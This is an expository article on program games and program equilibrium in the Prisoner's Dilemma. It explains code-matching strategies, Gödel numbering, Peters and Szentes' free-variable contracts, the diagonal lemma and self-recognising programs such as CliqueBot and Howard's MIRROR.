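# Conditional cooperation by code matching: free-variable strategies and FairBot in program games

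## Games in which the players are programs

In game theory, a program game is one in which each player submits a program that receives the other players' programs as input and returns an action. One way to cooperate conditionally in such a game is code matching, in which a program cooperates only if the opponent's code is exactly what the program's author specified. *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, by the economists Peters and Szentes (2009; final version published in *Econometrica* in 2012), works this out for strategies written in the language of arithmetic. The construction uses a free variable, a letter that stands for a value not yet filled in, and that value determines the code the opponent must have. Computer scientists and AI researchers have built other programs, called FairBots, that cooperate based on evidence about what the opponent will do, however its code is written.

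The usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, played once. Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) describes a version in which two programmers each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Both prefer two open disks to two closed ones, but each does best when their own disk is closed and the other's is open. In the table, Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

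| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Player 2 cooperates, Player 1 gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Player 2 defects, Player 1 gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gives Player 1 more in both cases, so it is strictly dominant. The table is symmetric, so the same is true for Player 2. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, the only combination of choices from which neither player gains by changing their own choice alone. It gives each player 1, while mutual cooperation would give each of them 3.

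*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) states the dilemma for any four payoffs in this order, and the argument for defection depends only on that order. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld describes the dilemma with money. Each player can either take \$1 or hand the other player \$3, so the possible payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0. A player who cares only about their own money takes the \$1, because their choice can't affect what the other player does.

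When two players play repeatedly, each can answer a defection in one round with a defection in the next. A single-round game doesn't allow this, so players can sustain cooperation only if one player's action depends on something about the other player in that same round.

### Submitting a program in place of an action

Program games supply the missing dependence. In Tennenholtz's setup, each player writes a program in an agreed programming language instead of choosing C or D directly. The players submit their programs at the same time, without seeing each other's, and cannot revise them afterwards. A computer then runs the programs, so any reaction to the other player has to happen inside them. This relies on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a list of instructions and a file, which another program can open and compare with other files.

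Write $p_1(p_2)$ for the action that program $p_1$ returns when it has $p_2$ as its input. If $u_1$ is Player 1's payoff from the table, then Player 1's payoff from a pair of programs is

$$U_1(p_1, p_2) = u_1\big(p_1(p_2),\; p_2(p_1)\big),$$

and Player 2's payoff has the same form. A pair $(p_1, p_2)$ is a program equilibrium if no other program $p_1'$ gives Player 1 more against $p_2$, and no other program $p_2'$ gives Player 2 more against $p_1$. In other words, it is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the moves are programs. (Tennenholtz also lets a program return probabilities, such as "cooperate with probability 0.7", in which case the payoffs are expected payoffs.)

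If both players submit a program that ignores its input and always defects, the pair is a program equilibrium, because neither player can change what the other's program does and the best payoff against a defector is 1. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that whenever fixed actions form a Nash equilibrium of the original game, the programs that always take those actions form a program equilibrium. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium even when programs can read each other's source code. If both players submit a program that always cooperates, the pair is not a program equilibrium, because either player could switch to the program that always defects and get 5.

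A cooperative equilibrium therefore needs programs that treat different opponents differently, so that a player loses by switching programs. The rules let a program react to any feature of its opponent's code, even an irrelevant one. Oesterheld gives the example of a program that cooperates if the fifth character of the opponent's code is an "a". Tennenholtz's example, a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, gives a cooperative equilibrium, and he extends the method to a wide range of payoffs in other games.

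### Programs that never stop

The payoff formula assumes that $p_1(p_2)$ exists, but a program may never output an action. For example, a program might run its opponent's program, with its own text as the input, and copy the resulting action. If both players submit this program, each run starts another without end, so neither program outputs an action and the payoff table doesn't define a payoff.

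Tennenholtz avoids the problem by restricting the programming language. His programs can assign values to variables, compare files and branch with IF, THEN and ELSE, but they cannot loop, so they always terminate. For richer languages, he requires each program to reach an action regardless of what the other players submit. A player whose program has a syntax error receives a payoff worse than any in the game, so nobody gains by submitting an invalid program.

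Later work varies the requirement that programs halt. Duclaux and colleagues restrict the players to a "mutually halting" set, in which every program returns an action against every program in the set. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies programs that make random choices, and requires only that the submitted programs halt against each other with probability 1. It leaves the outcome undefined otherwise, and compares a candidate best response only with alternatives that halt. Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) gives the option of counting an endless run as a default action, such as D. This defines an outcome for every pair of programs, but a referee could not apply the rule as it stands, because no general procedure can recognise every program that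 will run forever. Real competitions use time limits. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, recalls a tournament of short JavaScript programs that disqualified any entry whose code ran too long.

Peters and Szentes consider the restriction to machines that always halt arbitrary, so they enlarge the set of strategies until halting no longer matters. Their players submit definable contracts. A definable contract is a rule from numbers to permitted actions that a formula of arithmetic can express, whether or not a machine can carry it out.

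The paper's example is the function that gives 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones. Its formula has two free variables, $x$ for the input and $y$ for the output: "$y$ is 0 or 1, and there is a whole number $z$ with $2z = x + y$". When $x = 7$, the formula is true for $y = 1$, since $8 = 2 \times 4$, and false for $y = 0$, since 7 is odd. So the function's value at 7 is 1. The formula is true or false for each pair of numbers, and that alone determines the function's value, without anything having to be run.

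Some definable contracts are not computable, meaning that the formula fixes an action but no program could work out which one in every case. This does not affect the main results, because the contracts that Peters and Szentes use to build their equilibria under complete information are all computable. They remark that a reader who insists on real programs can restrict attention to Turing machines (the standard mathematical model of a computer).

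### Why "I cooperate if you cooperate" is not yet a strategy

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) shows that the obvious program or contract to write, a promise to do whatever the other player does, can fail to determine an outcome. If both players of the Prisoner's Dilemma promise to match the other's action, they keep their promises whether both cooperate, for a payoff of 3 each, or both defect, for a payoff of 1 each. Nothing in the promises selects between these outcomes. If Player 1 instead promises to match and Player 2 promises to mismatch, no outcome satisfies both promises, because one requires the actions to be the same and the other requires them to differ.

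Peters and Szentes illustrate this with firms that promise to match prices. Firm A offers to sell at a high price if its competitor, firm B, does the same, and threatens to sell at marginal cost otherwise, the price at which the last unit earns no profit. If B moves second and believes A, B's best reply is the high price. This depends on the order of moves, because B sets a price and A's commitment then determines what A will charge.

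Conditional contracts cause problems when the firms don't commit in a fixed order. If B sets the high price unconditionally, A should drop its offer and undercut B. To prevent that, B needs a conditional contract too, and the natural candidate is a copy of A's, which sets the high price if the other firm's price is high and marginal cost otherwise. But these two contracts are consistent both with both firms charging the high price and with both charging marginal cost. Other pairs of contracts contradict each other, for instance when each firm commits to a price strictly below the other's. Someone outside the game would have to pick an outcome, and the contracts were supposed to make such a mediator unnecessary.

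Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, do not regard this as a defect. They keep promises about actions and study coherent outcomes, those in which every player's action agrees with that player's own condition. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they find pairs of promises with zero, one, two, three and four coherent outcomes. For example, if Player 1 cooperates exactly when both cooperate, and Player 2 defects exactly when both defect, three outcomes are coherent, and only the one in which Player 1 cooperates and Player 2 defects is excluded. To the objection that promises can fit several outcomes or none, they reply that an ordinary game can also have several Nash equilibria, or none. This comparison is somewhat too favorable to promises, because a game with several Nash equilibria still has a definite payoff for every combination of moves, while two promises that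 fit two outcomes do not determine a payoff. Without a definite payoff, we cannot ask whether a player would gain by submitting something else, so we cannot say what a program equilibrium is.

To avoid circular commitments, Kalai and colleagues propose letting a commitment depend on the other player's commitment but never on the resulting action. Their example is two retailers who advertise in the same newspaper. If both write "\$500, but we will undercut any competitor's price by \$50", no pair of selling prices can satisfy both. Kalai and colleagues instead have each advertisement contain a posted price and a rule for responding to the other posted price. If both retailers post \$500 and promise to sell for \$50 less than the other's posted price, both sell at \$450. This removes the circularity because the posted prices are fixed before the selling prices are calculated.

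Tax law has a working example of the same thing. Pennsylvania exempts people who work there and live in another state if their home state has a "reciprocal" agreement. Peters and Szentes call this problem "better behaved" than the pricing one. Suppose state A wants to exempt residents of state B in return for the same favour. Exempting A's residents unconditionally would not help B, because A would then have no reason to exempt B's residents. A needs B to have a law like its own, so A's law has to refer to the text of B's law, not to the tax B ends up charging.

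The natural definition of a reciprocal contract is one that exempts the other state's residents if the other state offers a reciprocal contract, and otherwise does not. This definition uses the word it defines. One could add a special contract called "reciprocal" to the list of permitted ones and stipulate that two of them produce mutual exemption, but Peters and Szentes reject this as choosing the contracts to get the answer. It is also clumsy, because if A is to exempt fully and B only in part, the list needs two special contracts that refer to each other, and richer games need more. Peters and Szentes want a language in which players can already write such contracts without any special words.

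### Giving every text a number

Arithmetic is such a language, but its formulas are about numbers, and contracts are texts. A formula can refer to a contract through the contract's code number, a whole number assigned to each text so that different texts have different numbers. Logicians call this number the Gödel code, after Kurt Gödel.

In a toy language with seven symbols, each symbol can be given a digit: C is 1, D is 2, n is 3, the equals sign is 4, "if" is 5, "else" is 6, and the tally mark t is 7. One tally mark, t, stands for the number one, and tt stands for two. A text is coded by writing the digits of its symbols side by side, so "C if n = t else D" becomes 1534762. Anyone can turn the number back into the text digit by digit, so no two texts share a number.

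If n is the code number of the opponent's text, "C if n = t else D" is a complete strategy that cooperates when n = t and defects otherwise. Here is how it responds to four texts.

| Opponent's text | Code number | Response |
|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | cooperate |
| D | 2 | defect |
| C if n = tt else D | 15347762 | defect |
| = = if | 445 | defect |

The last text, "= = if", is gibberish and prescribes no action, so a promise to cooperate if the opponent cooperates would not determine what to do against it. The strategy in the toy language depends only on the text's number, and it defects because 445 is not 1. Peters and Szentes count it as a main advantage of their contracts that each one determines the action of the player who offers it, even when the other players' texts make no economic sense. They settle the separate question of what the player who wrote the gibberish does by admitting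 only definable contracts as moves in the game.

If two players have contracts $c_1$ and $c_2$ with code numbers $[c_1]$ and $[c_2]$, Player 1's action is $c_1([c_2])$ and Player 2's is $c_2([c_1])$. Both numbers are available as soon as the contracts are written, before either player acts, so the circularity that undermined the price-matching promises doesn't arise. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if each contract names one action for every code number, the pair has exactly one outcome.

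In the toy code, some numbers, such as 80, don't correspond to any text. Numbering all texts in order, shorter ones first, removes these gaps. The seven one-symbol texts take the numbers 1 to 7, the 49 two-symbol texts take 8 to 56, and so on, so every positive number decodes to some text. The choice of coding hardly matters because, as Peters and Szentes point out, a contract can include the definition of its own coding, which arithmetic can also express. A judge who has never heard of Gödel could follow the definition and calculate the number, so the players only have to agree in advance on the language they write in.

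## A strategy with a free variable and a fixed target

The toy strategy "C if n = t else D" cooperates with a single text, the one whose code number is 1. Peters and Szentes start from the same strategy with a letter in place of the number:

$$\gamma_x(n) = \begin{cases} C & \text{if } n = x,\\ D & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the target, the code number that the opponent's strategy must have for this one to cooperate. The strategy's author chooses $x$ and writes it into the text as an ordinary number before submitting. The value of $n$ comes from the opponent's text after both players have submitted.

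Until the author chooses a value for $x$, the text is a template rather than a strategy, because it doesn't determine an action. Against an opponent whose code number is 1, for example, it cooperates if $x$ is 1 and defects otherwise. The formula "$x < 4$" is incomplete in the same way, since it is neither true nor false until $x$ has a value. A definable contract has two free variables, but the template's formula has three. It therefore describes a rule that needs two numbers as input, and a two-player game supplies only one, the opponent's code number.

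The template has a code number because the coding depends only on the symbols, not on their meaning. If we add x to the toy language as an eighth symbol, with the digit 8, then "C if n = x else D" becomes 1534862. Players cannot submit this text, but they can refer to it by its number.

### Filling in the target

Each whole number gives a different strategy, and most of them are useless. The number 445 encodes the text "= = if", which the rules don't allow as a move, so $\gamma_{445}$ defects against everybody. The strategy $\gamma_2$ cooperates only with "D", the text that always defects, and it gets 0 when it does.

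The first target to try is the unconditional cooperator, "C", whose code number is 1. If Player 1 submits $\gamma_1$ and Player 2 submits "C", Player 1's strategy receives the number 1 and cooperates. Player 2's strategy always cooperates, so each player gets 3.

Player 2 has no reason to switch. Any other text has a different code number, so $\gamma_1$ would defect against it and Player 2 would get at most 1. But Player 2's strategy cooperates no matter what Player 1 submits, so Player 1 can get 5 instead of 3 by submitting "D". The two strategies therefore cooperate with each other but are not a program equilibrium.

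To deter Player 1 as well, Player 2 should submit a conditional strategy, but the obvious choice, one that targets the $\gamma_1$ Player 1 just used, fails. The code number of $\gamma_1$ is 1534762, so Player 2 submits $\gamma_{1534762}$, which cooperates because Player 1's strategy matches its target. But the target of $\gamma_1$ is still 1, which is no longer the code number of Player 2's strategy. Player 1 therefore defects and gets 5, and Player 2 gets 0.

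Repeating this construction gives a sequence of strategies in which $s_0$ is "C", $s_1$ is $\gamma_1$, $s_2$ is $\gamma_{1534762}$, and each later strategy has the code number of the previous one as its target. In the tax example of Peters and Szentes, $s_2$ is A's law that exempts B's residents if and only if B has a law that exempts A's residents if and only if A exempts B's unconditionally. The payoffs for the first four strategies are as follows, with the row player's payoff first.

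| | $s_0$ | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| $s_1$ | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| $s_2$ | 5, 0 | 0, 5 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| $s_3$ | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 5 | 1, 1 |

Both players cooperate only in the three cells at the top left, and in each of those at least one player has submitted the unconditional cooperator. Adding $s_4$, $s_5$ and so on doesn't change this, because two conditional strategies from the chain would cooperate with each other only if each came immediately after the other, which is impossible.

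No pair of strategies from the chain is a program equilibrium, however long the chain is. In an equilibrium, each player gets the most they can against the other's strategy. Against $s_1$, that maximum is 3, which a player gets by submitting $s_0$. Against any other strategy in the chain, it is 5. A player gets 5 against $s_0$ by defecting, and against $s_k$ with $k \ge 2$ by submitting $s_{k-1}$, because $s_k$ cooperates with $s_{k-1}$ while $s_{k-1}$ defects against $s_k$. No outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma gives one player 5 and the other at least 3, so both maxima would have to be 3. Both players would then have to submit $s_1$, but two copies of $s_1$ defect against each other, which gives each player less than 3.

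The first member of the chain cooperates unconditionally, so nobody has a reason to cooperate with it. Peters and Szentes write out a reciprocal law for a chain with no beginning. It exempts residents of any state that exempts any state that exempts any state, and so on forever. They regard this infinite regress as the essence of reciprocity, but nobody can submit an infinitely long law. In *Contractible Contracts in Common Agency Problems*, Szentes (2015) finds the same regress among firms that deal with the same customers. He proposes a self-referential contract, which replaces the endless conditions with a single one, though he warns that it is not obvious how to construct a set of contracts that includes such a contract.

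### Why a literal target fails

What the players need is easy to state. Suppose Player 1 submits $\gamma_a$ and Player 2 submits $\gamma_b$. Both cooperate exactly when each target is the other strategy's code number:

$$a = [\gamma_b] \quad\text{and}\quad b = [\gamma_a].$$

If two such numbers existed, the pair would be a program equilibrium. Each player would get 3, and a player who switched to any other text would no longer match the opponent's target and would get at most 1. In the simplest case, $a = b$, both players submit the same text, which contains its own code number. This requires a number $m$ with $m = [\gamma_m]$.

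No such number exists in the toy language. The text of $\gamma_m$ consists of $m$ tally marks and six other symbols, so its code number has $m + 6$ digits and is far larger than $m$. In the chain above, the text of $s_2$ contains 1,534,762 tally marks, so its code number has 1,534,768 digits, and $s_3$ would need a number of tally marks equal to that code number.

The argument works for any coding in which a text's code number exceeds every number written in the text. Under such a coding, $[\gamma_m]$ is greater than $m$ for every $m$, so $m = [\gamma_m]$ would make $m$ greater than itself. Two strategies that refer to each other don't escape, because

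$$a = [\gamma_b] > b = [\gamma_a] > a,$$

which is impossible for the same reason.

Many ordinary codings have this property. Numbering the texts in order, shorter ones first, gives $\gamma_1$ the much smaller number 210,646, but a text with $m + 6$ symbols still gets a number greater than $m$. Gödel's original coding raises each of the primes 2, 3, 5 and so on to a power that depends on the symbol in the corresponding position, then multiplies the results. A text with $m$ tally marks then has a code number of at least $2^m$, which is also greater than $m$. Kripke (2020), in *Gödel's Theorem and Direct Self-Reference*, calls it clearly impossible for a formula to contain its own number under this coding.

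Writing the targets in decimal makes the texts much shorter, but it doesn't help with a code that puts the symbols' digits side by side. If every symbol has a two-digit code from 11 to 99, a ten-digit target alone adds 20 digits to the code number of the text that contains it.

Peters and Szentes state the difficulty more cautiously. They write that one might have expected to need a strategy $c^*$ with code number $n^*$ that cooperates exactly when the opponent's code number is $n^*$. For an arbitrary $n^*$, the strategy with that target won't have that code number, which leaves "a fixed point problem that, in fact, does not have a solution in general". A fixed point here is a target that equals the code number of the strategy with that target. Some codings do have one, so the qualifier "in general" is necessary.

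### Codings that allow it

Kripke constructs a coding in which some formulas contain their own code numbers. He first changes Gödel's coding to use only the primes from 3 upwards, so that every code number is odd. He then assigns even numbers to the formulas that contain their own numbers. For every property that a formula of arithmetic can express, one of these formulas attributes that property to its own code number.

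A cruder version of the same trick works in the toy language. Suppose we double every old code number and add 1, so that "C" becomes 3, "D" becomes 5 and every text has an odd number. We then change the number of the text "C if n = tt else D" to 2. Different texts still have different numbers, and anyone can still calculate the number from the text and the text from the number. But $\gamma_2$, which used to cooperate only with the unconditional defector, now cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If both players submit it, each gets a payoff of 3, and neither can gain by switching.

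Peters and Szentes's framework permits such a coding, since it allows any one-to-one numbering of texts that arithmetic can define. Still, the exception for $\gamma_2$ has much the same fault as adding a special contract called "reciprocal" to the list, because it writes the desired answer into the rules. Kripke's coding is less open to this complaint, since it treats every property alike, but he too calls it somewhat artificial.

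He finds it more natural to add names to the language. If "Jack" names the sentence "Jack is short", the sentence is about itself. This isn't a vicious circle, because the marks exist before anyone interprets them. The toy language could likewise have a ninth symbol, r, with the digit 9. The text "C if n = r else D" has the code number 1534962 whatever r means, so the players can then agree that r stands for 1534962. This strategy also cooperates only with its own copy. It works under the original toy code, but it requires both players to accept the meaning of a new word in advance, and Peters and Szentes set out to avoid special words.

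Whether a text can contain its own code number also depends on how the language writes numbers. Grabmayr and Visser (2020), in *Self-reference Upfront*, study codings they call monotonic, in which every expression has a larger code number than any expression inside it. If the language writes numbers as tally marks, no text can contain the numeral for its own code number under a monotonic coding. The numeral for $m$ contains the numerals for all smaller numbers, and their code numbers increase at each step, so its own code number is at least $m$. A strategy that contains this numeral must therefore have a code number greater than $m$.

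Grabmayr and Visser show that the argument breaks down with a more compact notation based on doubling. They construct a monotonic coding in which any formula with a blank can be filled with a number that is the code number of the resulting text. They list all expressions in blocks, where block $k$ ends at place $2^{k+4}$, and in that last place they put the $k$-th formula with the number $2^{k+4}$ written into its blank. The parts of the formula have to come earlier in the list. They fit because each block after the first has $2^{k+3}$ places, and the formula and its parts need at most $3k + 12$. Other numerals fill the remaining places. The construction needs the compact notation because a numeral made of tally marks would have too many parts to fit.

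A stricter condition, which Grabmayr and Visser credit to the logician Volker Halbach, would rule this out. It treats the numeral for a text's code number as a kind of quotation of the text. Since a quotation contains what it quotes, the numeral must have a larger code number than the text. No text can then contain the numeral for its own code number, in any notation, because that numeral would need a smaller code number than the text as a part of it and a larger one as its quotation.

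Grabmayr and Visser doubt that every reasonable coding must meet this condition. If a language has a symbol for squaring, 13 symbols are enough to write $2^{1024}$, a number with 309 digits, by applying ten squaring signs to a three-symbol expression for 2. But if the alphabet has 16 symbols and shorter texts are numbered first, every 13-symbol text has a code number below $10^{16}$. So a text can contain a number much larger than its own code number, even under an ordinary coding. The general proof that literal targets fail therefore no longer works, though this doesn't by itself produce a strategy with the right target.

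### Using the template's own number

An author might also fill the template with the template's own code number, 1534862, which is available before $x$ has a value. This gives $\gamma_{1534862}$, a complete strategy that anyone can submit, but its target is the unfilled template, which still contains the letter x. The filled and unfilled texts are different, so they have different code numbers, and if both players submit $\gamma_{1534862}$, both defect.

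The target is wrong by exactly one step, since the number belongs to the template and the players need the number of the strategy made from it. Peters and Szentes therefore restate the fixed-point problem so that a strategy can calculate its target from the number written in it. For each $n$, let $c_n$ be the strategy that cooperates exactly when the opponent's code number is $g(n)$, where $g$ is some function that arithmetic can define. A self-matching strategy then requires a number $n^*$ with

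$$[c_{n^*}] = g(n^*).$$

The literal targets of $\gamma_x$ are the case $g(n) = n$. With another choice of $g$, the number in the text can be much smaller than the target, and the proof that $m$ would have to exceed itself no longer applies.

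## How a strategy can take itself as the target

To supply the missing step, Peters and Szentes use a second template:

$$c_x(n) = \begin{cases} C & \text{if } n = [\langle x\rangle(x)],\\ D & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

As in $\gamma_x$, $n$ is the opponent's code number and $x$ is a blank that the author fills before submitting. But the number in the blank is no longer the target itself. The strategy calculates its target from that number in three steps:

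1. Decode $x$ to get the text whose code number is $x$. The angle brackets in $\langle x\rangle$ stand for this step.
2. Wherever that text contains the free variable, write the number $x$ in its place. The result is $\langle x\rangle(x)$.
3. Calculate the code number of the new text, as the square brackets indicate.

The old template's code number, 1534862, decodes to "C if n = x else D". Replacing x with that number, written as 1,534,862 tally marks, gives "C if n = tt…t else D", which is the strategy $\gamma_{1534862}$. Its code number consists of the digits 1534, then 1,534,862 sevens, then 62. If the decoded text has no x, nothing is replaced, and the calculation returns the number it started with. For instance, 1 decodes to "C", which encodes to 1 again.

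In the toy code, we can work directly on the digits instead of the texts. The letter x has the digit 8 and the tally mark has the digit 7, so we replace every 8 in a number n with a row of n sevens. For example, the text "x" has the code number 8, which becomes 77,777,777.

Peters and Szentes cite a standard result of mathematical logic that arithmetic can define this calculation, so a contract can spell it out without new vocabulary. The full definition would be too long to write in the toy language, so a ninth symbol, d, with the digit 9, abbreviates it. Unlike r in the previous section, which stood for the code number of one particular strategy, d stands for a calculation that doesn't refer to any strategy.

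### Filling the template with its own code number

In the toy language, the new template is "C if n = d x else D", and its code number is $k = 15{,}349{,}862$. Replacing $x$ with $k$ tally marks gives the finished strategy $c_k$, "C if n = d tt…t else D".

To find this strategy's target, we apply d to the number in its text.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Start with $k$ | 15349862 |
| Decode it | C if n = d x else D |
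| Write $k$ in place of x | C if n = d tt…t else D (15,349,862 tally marks) |
| Encode the result | 15349, then 15,349,862 sevens, then 62 |

The text in the third row matches the finished strategy symbol for symbol. The target, which is the number in the last row, is therefore the strategy's own code number.

The same argument works for any coding that arithmetic can define. Let $k = [c_x]$. Decoding $k$ gives back the template, so $\langle k\rangle = c_x$. Writing $k$ into the template gives $\langle k\rangle(k) = c_k$. The target is the code number of this text, so

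$$c_k(n) = \begin{cases} C & \text{if } n = [c_k],\\ D & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the notation of the previous section, $g(n) = [\langle n\rangle(n)]$ and the fixed point $n^*$ is $k$.

When we filled the old template with its own number, the resulting strategy compared its opponent with the unfilled template instead of with itself. The new template does the filling before it compares anything. The size argument against literal targets doesn't rule out $c_k$, because the strategy contains instructions for calculating its own code number rather than the number itself. Its text contains only the number 15,349,862, while its target has 15,349,869 digits. The strategy therefore doesn't need a specially designed coding like Kripke's.

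Writing the strategy is also not circular. The author writes the template, calculates its code number and copies that number into the blank, so each step uses only what already exists.

### The same construction with strings

A programmer would use pieces of text (strings) instead of code numbers. Suppose the function `fill(text, value)` replaces each `@` in a text with the given value in quotation marks. It goes through the text once and leaves alone any `@` inside the copies it has inserted. Two lines then produce the strategy:

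```
template = 't = @; if opponent == fill(t, t) then C else D'
strategy = fill(template, template)
```

The template has one `@`. The second line replaces it with a quoted copy of the template, and the result is the program that the author submits:

```
t = "t = @; if opponent == fill(t, t) then C else D"; if opponent == fill(t, t) then C else D
```

When a computer runs this program, the following happens:

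1. The first instruction stores the quoted text in `t`. Now `t` is the template, with its `@` still unfilled.
2. The expression `fill(t, t)` replaces the `@` in the template with a quoted copy of the template. This is exactly what the author did, so it gives the same result, the full text of the submitted program.
3. The program compares this text with the opponent's text. It returns C if they are identical and D if they differ anywhere.

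Here `t` corresponds to $x$, and `fill(t, t)` corresponds to $\langle x\rangle(x)$. The quotation marks turn a text into something another text can contain, as the numeral does in arithmetic. The final encoding has no counterpart here because the program can compare texts directly.

If the programming language has no `fill` function, the author has to define one inside the template. That definition must refer to `@` without writing it, for example by its ASCII code, 64. Otherwise `fill` would also replace the `@` in its own definition.

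If we replace the comparison with an instruction to print, we get a self-printing program, which programmers call a quine:

```
t = "t = @; print fill(t, t)"; print fill(t, t)
```

A quine is a program that outputs its own text. Tennenholtz remarks that a program can easily print itself by opening its own file. A quine doesn't need access to a file, because it rebuilds its text from a quoted part of its code.

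### The diagonal lemma and the recursion theorem

The general principle is the diagonal lemma. In its usual form, it states that for every property a formula of arithmetic can express, some sentence is true exactly when its own code number has that property. To prove it, we take the formula "$[\langle x\rangle(x)]$ has the property", let $k$ be its code number, and substitute $k$ for $x$. The resulting sentence attributes the property to the code number of $\langle k\rangle(k)$, and $\langle k\rangle(k)$ is that sentence. A strategy needs a slightly more general version because its formula must keep free variables for the input and the output, but the substitution is the same.

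The logic course notes *Self-reference Theorem* illustrate the substitution in English. If we replace the free variable x in "x contains fewer than ten words" with the expression itself in quotation marks, we get a true sentence, so the expression "satisfies itself". The notes also consider "x does not satisfy itself", which appears to satisfy itself if and only if it doesn't. The self-matching strategy avoids this paradox because it only checks whether two numbers are equal, and they always either are or aren't.

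The corresponding result for programs is the recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938. Let $f(e, n)$ be any computable rule that takes a program text $e$ and an input $n$. The theorem guarantees that some program responds to every input $n$ with $f(e, n)$, where $e$ is that program's own text. An author can therefore write a program as though it had its own text available. For example, if $f(e, n)$ is C when $e = n$ and D otherwise, the resulting program is a self-matching strategy.

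In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues call this strategy CliqueBot, because it cooperates only with the clique of agents identical to itself. They use the diagonal lemma to show that a formula of arithmetic implements it, and they informally call both the lemma and Kleene's theorem "quining". The economist Nakayama used a recursion theorem to prove that some programs recognize similar programs as well as themselves.

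### Two copies form a program equilibrium

Let $S$ be the finished strategy $c_k$, and suppose Player 1 submits it. Player 2 can submit $S$ too, or a different text, which either cooperates with $S$ or defects against it.

| Player 2 submits | Player 1's action | Player 2's action | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $S$ | C | C | 3 | 3 |
| Another text that cooperates with $S$ | D | C | 5 | 0 |
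| Another text that defects against $S$ | D | D | 1 | 1 |

If both players submit $S$, each strategy receives the number $[S]$, which is its target, so both cooperate and each player gets 3. If Player 2 submits a different text, that text has a different code number because the coding is one-to-one, so Player 1's copy of $S$ defects and Player 2 gets 0 or 1. Switching therefore lowers Player 2's payoff by at least 2. The game is symmetric, so Player 1 also loses at least 2 by switching. The pair $(S, S)$ is therefore a program equilibrium.

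The proof works for any Prisoner's Dilemma, as Tennenholtz points out, because a player who deviates gets at most the payoff from mutual defection, which is lower than the payoff from mutual cooperation.

No opponent can exploit $S$ as it could the unconditional cooperator, because $S$ cooperates only with its own copy, which also cooperates. LaVictoire and colleagues call a program "unexploitable" if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, and CliqueBot has this property. Two copies of $S$ have each other as their targets, unlike any two conditional strategies from the chain in the previous section.

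$S$ also exploits the text "C", which always cooperates, by defecting against it and getting 5. It gets 1 against "D", the same as "D" gets against its own copy, so a player who expects the opponent to submit "D" loses nothing by submitting $S$ instead.

### A finite text for an endless condition

In the tax example, $S$ is a law under which state A exempts the residents of state B if and only if B's law is $S$. B's law is $S$ only if B exempts the residents of any state whose law is $S$. If we keep replacing $S$ with its definition, we get the infinitely long reciprocal law from the previous section. Peters and Szentes regard $S$ as a finite way of writing this infinitely long law.

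The template already contains the regress. It makes exemption depend on a condition $x$, which it leaves open, and requires that if the text encoded by $x$ also depends on a condition, that condition must be $x$ too. Once the author fills the blank with the template's own number, every level of the regress has the same condition, so a single text covers all of them.

The naive definition of a reciprocal contract uses the term it defines. Peters and Szentes compare it to the Bellman equation of dynamic programming, which defines the value function of a decision problem in terms of itself. Economists accept such a definition when they can find a function that satisfies the equation. Similarly, the circular definition of a reciprocal contract is legitimate because the text $c_k$ satisfies it.

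However, the endless condition is an interpretation of $S$, not a procedure for applying it. A judge applies the law by calculating one number and comparing it with another. The law is also stricter than the condition in words, because $S$ would tax residents of a neighbouring state whose law was equally reciprocal but worded differently.

### Earlier routes to the same strategy

The strategy is older than the free-variable construction. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, arrived at it from Anatol Rapoport's 1966 philosophical argument that two fully rational players in the same situation will reach the same decision, just as two good students will get the same answer to a sum. Each can therefore reason that if they cooperate, the other will too. To avoid questions of free will and backwards causation, Howard replaced the players with computer programs that receive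 each other's code. He credits the idea to the game theorist Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads. LaVictoire and colleagues point out that Binmore himself considered cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma irrational.

Howard calls his self-matching strategy MIRROR and imagines a tournament in which every program plays every other program once. In his version of the dilemma, each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. With five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect, each defector gets 1 from each of its nine games, totaling 9. Each copy of MIRROR gets 2 from each of the four other copies and 1 from each of the five defectors, totaling 13. A single copy among nine defectors would do no worse than they do, since all ten programs would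 get 9. Howard also notes that a small group of other programs could not exploit a population of self-recognizing ones.

He then had to show that a program can recognize itself. His first version is an algorithm in ordinary English, made up of instructions followed by a copy of those instructions in quotation marks. The instructions are to check that the other algorithm begins with the quoted text and that the rest is the same text in quotation marks, so only an exact copy passes.

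The full version of Howard's program is 37 lines of BASIC. The first 18 lines are instructions, and the next 18 repeat their text as data, each after the word DATA. The last line is END. The program reads its opponent's code line by line and goes through its own data twice. On the first pass it puts a line number in front of each item and compares the result with the opponent's instructions. On the second pass it also inserts the word DATA and compares the result with the opponent's data lines. The data serve the same purpose as the quoted text in `fill(t, t)`, because the program uses them once as instructions and once as a quotation. As Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge observe, the program only prints "Same Program" or "Different Program", so a player would still have to add the choice between C and D.

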